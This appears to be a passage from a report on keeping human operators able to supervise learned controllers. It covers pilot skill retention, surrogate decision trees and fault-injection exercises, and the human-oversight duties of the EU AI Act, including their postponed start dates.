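Some skills need more practice to maintain than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Supervising a learned controller requires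 the same kind of thinking.

A surrogate could help keep those skills in use, though an operator may stop looking at a readable tree that is only displayed on a second screen. An engineer can collect states in which the tree and the teacher disagree, find out in simulation which was right, and give the operator a few as exercises during quiet periods. Mixing known faults into her normal work would also show how many she catches, much as airport security inserts artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans.

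### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewing decisions afterwards would therefore probably not be enough on its own. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

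- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

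The Act does not set a response time or require a readable surrogate. A surrogate could serve as one of the tools for interpreting output if it describes the controller accurately enough. The duty to allow interruption is harder to meet in fast systems. For example, switching off a cart-pole controller drops the pole. In such systems, the stop button has to hand control to an automatic backup rather than to the person who presses it.

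The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists directly, including safety components in the supply of electricity, and the later date covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. A topology controller like the one in the grid study might fall under the earlier date, depending on whether regulators regard it as a safety component or an ordinary tool for running the grid.
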